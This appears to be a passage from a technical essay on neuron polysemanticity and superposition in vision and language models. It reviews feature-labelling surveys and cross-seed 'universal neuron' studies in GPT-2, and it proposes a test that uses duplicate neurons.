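However, their formulas would be a poor starting point for such a count because the search is biased against overlapping concepts. Suppose a neuron is active on 100 pixels, of which concept A covers 60, B covers 50, and C covers 30. A shares 45 of these pixels with B and none with C. If the formula already contains A, adding B raises the number of pixels explained from 60 to 65, while adding C raises it to 90. The search would therefore add C before B, although B covers more of the pixels where the neuron is active. The concepts in a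 formula would then overlap less than the concepts the neuron responds to.

The low resolution of late layers creates a bias in the opposite direction. A neuron in a late layer has one activation for each large patch of the image, and Mu and Andreas stretched these activations to match the pixels. A neuron that detects cars may therefore seem active on the road beneath them, and the search could add "road" to its formula. We could avoid both biases by measuring the neuron's response to each concept only in photographs without the other concept, as in the matched-pair design.

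*PURE* (2024) splits polysemantic vision neurons into purer features, so it could supply features that have no labels. But those features would come from the neurons being tested, which could affect how often the features seem to occur together.

Scene classes also complicate the test. A network that must assign one label to each photograph treats its classes as exclusive, and few photographs show two scenes, such as a bullring and a tennis court. Two scenes that activate the same neuron will therefore almost never appear together, but the same is true of any two scenes chosen at random. Objects such as beds and lamps are more informative because they can appear together.

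Training with one label per photograph may also weaken the incentive to keep co-occurring features apart. In the earlier example of two features on one linear unit, both were lost when both were present. If the network needs only one of them to choose the label, the resulting error is half as large. In the lopsided version, where only the weaker feature is lost, there may be no error if the label depends on the stronger one. Losing background objects that help identify the scene would still increase the error. Even so, finding that an image classifier mixes co-occurring classes would be weaker evidence against superposition than the same finding in a network that had to report both.

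### What surveys of language models add

Mu and Andreas also applied their method to a language model that decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. One neuron was active when the second sentence contained "eating", "sitting" or "sleeping". In this model's data, some words like these are strongly associated with one answer, such as "sleeping" with a contradiction.

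The neuron may therefore combine these words because they support the same answer, and combining them would be useful even if neurons were plentiful. A short sentence also rarely contains two of these verbs, so their joint rate would be low in any case.

If mixing features caused many errors, we might expect a network to be less accurate when its mixed neurons were active. In the scene classifier, accuracy was somewhat higher when neurons with well-fitting formulas were active (a correlation of 0.31). In the sentence model, accuracy was lower when such neurons were active (−0.60), apparently because the neurons that were easiest to describe used crude shortcuts. Neither correlation is much evidence about interference, since a formula can fit a neuron badly just because nobody labelled the feature it detects.

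Most surveys of language models count the things a neuron responds to. According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, Geva et al. (2020) found an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns per neuron examined in a small language model. Several patterns can be facets of one meaning, so a neuron may have fewer unrelated features than patterns. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* describes a GPT2-Medium neuron that responds to commas in lists, adjectives such as "small" and "tired", and some prepositions. A token cannot be a comma, an adjective and a preposition at once, so these features, like those of the neurons for two-word phrases, would have a joint rate of zero whichever neuron was examined.

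Neurons that correspond to clean features seem to be less common in language models than in vision models, and Elhage and colleagues say they seem rare in large language models. Bills et al. (2023) used a language model to describe neurons and found that larger models had fewer neurons with good descriptions. However, a neuron without a good description does not necessarily mix unrelated features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that a concept may matter to a model without matching any category familiar to people. A neuron for such a concept could look as mixed as the one for vertical rails.

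A polysemantic neuron can also be mistaken for a monosemantic one. *Mechanistic?* (2024) cites Bolukbasi et al. (2021) among the evidence that neurons respond to disparate concepts. That 2021 paper found that the strongest examples for a random direction looked coherent about as often as those for a neuron. *Feature Visualization* also found that random directions in InceptionV1 often seemed meaningful, though less often than neurons did. As with the "prime factors" neuron, a coherent set of top examples is therefore weak evidence that a neuron is monosemantic.

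### Do the same neurons appear again?

Comparing independently trained networks doesn't require judging which features are unrelated. Elhage and colleagues noted that neurons in different networks should often mix the same features if correlations in the data determine the mixtures, but not if chance does. Olah and colleagues had found curve detectors in several vision networks, but described their evidence that features recur across networks as anecdotal.

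In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared neurons across five GPT2 models that differed only in their random seed. They recorded every neuron's activations on 100 million tokens of text. For each neuron in one model, they found the neuron in each of the other four whose activations correlated most strongly with its own.

With tens of thousands of candidates, even a neuron without a true counterpart will correlate fairly strongly with at least one of them. To correct for this, the researchers also found the neuron's best match among random mixtures of the other model's neurons. They subtracted its correlation with that mixture from its best correlation with a single neuron, averaged the difference over the four models, and called the neuron "universal" if the result exceeded 0.5.

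In GPT2-medium, only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) passed, compared with 4.16% in GPT2-small and 1.26% in Pythia-160M. These were favourable conditions, since the models compared had the same design and training data. Neurons that had a close counterpart in one model usually had one in the others too, so a single unusual run does not explain the low figure.

The neurons that did recur usually had clear interpretations. Gurnee and colleagues inspected many of them by hand and wrote several hundred automatic tests based on grammatical labels and properties of words. The most common kind of neuron responded to a particular word or part of a word. Others responded to the position in the text, the previous token, a grammatical form, or a topic such as places in Canada. For 18 of the 26 English letters, a neuron responded most to the letter itself and less to tokens beginning with it.

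Most of the neurons that recurred had one obvious meaning. Few neurons of any kind recurred, so mixed neurons must rarely recur, at least with the whole mixture intact.

Neurons that don't recur may be much more mixed than the examples from vision suggest. Gurnee and colleagues looked at the distribution of each neuron's total input before the nonlinearity. For recurring neurons, the input was usually negative with occasional large positive values, as we would expect of a neuron that detects one sparse feature. For the rest, the distribution was close to normal, with a kurtosis of about 3.

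A neuron that mixes only two sparse features would not produce a nearly normal distribution like this. If each feature is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, and contributes equally to the total, the kurtosis is about 50 with two features, 4 with 100, and 3.1 with 1,000. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. Typical neurons may therefore combine small contributions from a large number of features. This evidence is only suggestive, because a few quantities that vary continuously on every input could also produce a normal distribution.

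Avoidance could be easier to measure if neurons do mix many features. In the earlier example of 10,000 features in 100 exclusive topics, 300 neurons with two random features each would yield only about three same-topic pairs in total. A single neuron with 100 random features would average 49 such pairs among its 4,950, so one neuron would be enough to detect a reduction by half. But someone would have to identify all 100 features independently of the neuron.

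### Matching neurons is not matching mixtures

The comparison across seeds matches whole neurons, and the correlation between two neurons can hide both similarities and differences in the features they mix. If the features are independent and contribute equally, the correlation depends on how many features the neurons share.

| Neuron in one model | Neuron in another | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
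| A and B | A and B | 1 |
| A and B | A only | 0.71 |
| A and B | A and C | 0.5 |
| Ten features | Ten features, three of them the same | 0.3 |
| A, and B, which is a hundredth as common | A, and C, which is as rare as B | 0.99 |

The neurons with three of ten features in common would fail the threshold of 0.5 even before subtracting the baseline. Yet three of the 45 feature pairs on the first neuron, or about 7%, would also share a neuron in the other model. If each feature were assigned at random to one of the 4,096 neurons in a GPT2-medium layer, a pair would recur once in 4,096 cases, so 7% is about 270 times the chance rate. Pairs of features can therefore recur far more often than chance even when few neurons do.

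The last row shows the opposite problem. Measured by correlation, the two neurons would count as practically identical, although their rare features differ. The theory predicts the clearest avoidance for these combinations of a common and a rare feature, so a correlation would miss the most informative mixtures.

A later study, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025), suggests that partial matches are common. It compared five GPT-2 Small models on 5 million tokens. Three quarters of the way through training, 11.33% of neurons passed a threshold of 0.4, 5.71% passed 0.5, and 2.41% passed 0.6. There seems to be no clear divide between neurons that recur and neurons that do not. We would expect this if many neurons shared part of their mixture with a neuron in another model, though neurons with different but correlated features could produce the same pattern.

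Nandan and colleagues also followed the neurons through training. A quarter of the way through, 4.74% of them passed the threshold of 0.5, and more than 80% of these still passed at later stages. If training gradually separated chance mixtures into neurons with one meaning each, we would expect the share to rise substantially. It rose by only about one percentage point, so any such separation must have happened mostly in the first quarter of training or affected few neurons.

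They also report that removing the recurring neurons changed the models' predictions substantially, while removing all the others had a minimal effect. If that were literally true, about 94% of the neurons would be nearly useless, which is hard to believe. Their methods description calls the other neurons controls, so the comparison may have used a smaller group. This result is not good evidence that mixed neurons are unimportant.

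### Why low recurrence fits both accounts

Incidental polysemanticity predicts low recurrence, but superposition predicts almost the same for rare, nearly independent features, because many arrangements of them have practically the same error.

Even if superposition never put co-occurring features on the same neuron, the same pairs of features would recur across models barely more often than under random pairing. Suppose a layer has 1,000 features on 500 neurons, two on each. If the pairing is random, each feature has 999 possible partners, so on average about 0.5 of the 500 pairs will appear again in a second model. Now suppose the features fall into ten topics of 100, and training never pairs features from the same topic. Each feature still has 900 possible partners, so the expected number of repeated pairs rises only to about 0.56.

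Comparing seeds can therefore reveal a preference for particular partners, but not a general avoidance of features that occur together. If each feature had only five suitable partners, about 100 of the 500 pairs would recur. The GPT2 results are evidence against a strong version of the theory, in which the data largely determine each neuron's complete mixture, but not against the weaker version, in which training only rules out the worst partners.

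High recurrence among mixed neurons would have been more decisive, because chance pairings could not easily produce it. Some recurrence may exist below the level of whole neurons. *Signal in the Noise* found similar patterns of interference in two language models, although the interfering features may not share neurons.

Results from vision are also mixed. Gurnee and colleagues cite Li et al. (2016), who found that networks learned the same low-dimensional subspaces but not the same individual directions within them. So networks could represent much the same features but distribute them differently among their neurons. To compare how neurons mix features across models, we would need a common list of features and a record of which ones share a neuron in each model.

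The surveys described here show that many neurons respond to several things, and that few neurons in language models recur across seeds. None of them counts how often the features on a mixed neuron occur together and compares the result with matched pairs, so they do not test the prediction about co-occurrence.

### A possible test with duplicate neurons

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* reports an unexplained result that could help. Gurnee and colleagues were surprised to find many apparent duplicates within the same model, including 105 neurons that responded to the start of a text. Duplicating a neuron seems wasteful, since one neuron with larger output weights could have the same effect.

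Gurnee and colleagues suggest several explanations for duplicate neurons. Weight decay may favour spreading a computation over several neurons, or the duplicates may be left over from an earlier stage of training. Several neurons with independent errors may also give a more accurate average. The most relevant possibility here is that duplicates respond to the same common feature, but each also responds to different rare ones. Gurnee and colleagues found that very few duplicates had the same weights, which fits both this explanation and the one about averaging.

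If it is right, duplicates would make rare features easier to find. As noted for the French neuron, searching only in text without the common feature would miss rare features that usually accompany it. Suppose two neurons both respond to a common feature A with strength 1, and one also responds to a rare feature B with strength 0.5. Subtracting one neuron's total from the other's before the nonlinearity removes A and leaves a difference of 0.5 whenever B is present, whether or not A is.

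Researchers could use these differences to suggest candidates for B, and then label a new sample of text for A and B without looking at the neurons. They could then compare how often A appears with B to how often it appears with other features that are as rare as B but do not share a neuron with A. If superposition puts features that often appear together in separate neurons, A should appear with B less often than with the others. The method would fail if the duplicates responded to A with different strengths or if most of the difference between them were noise.
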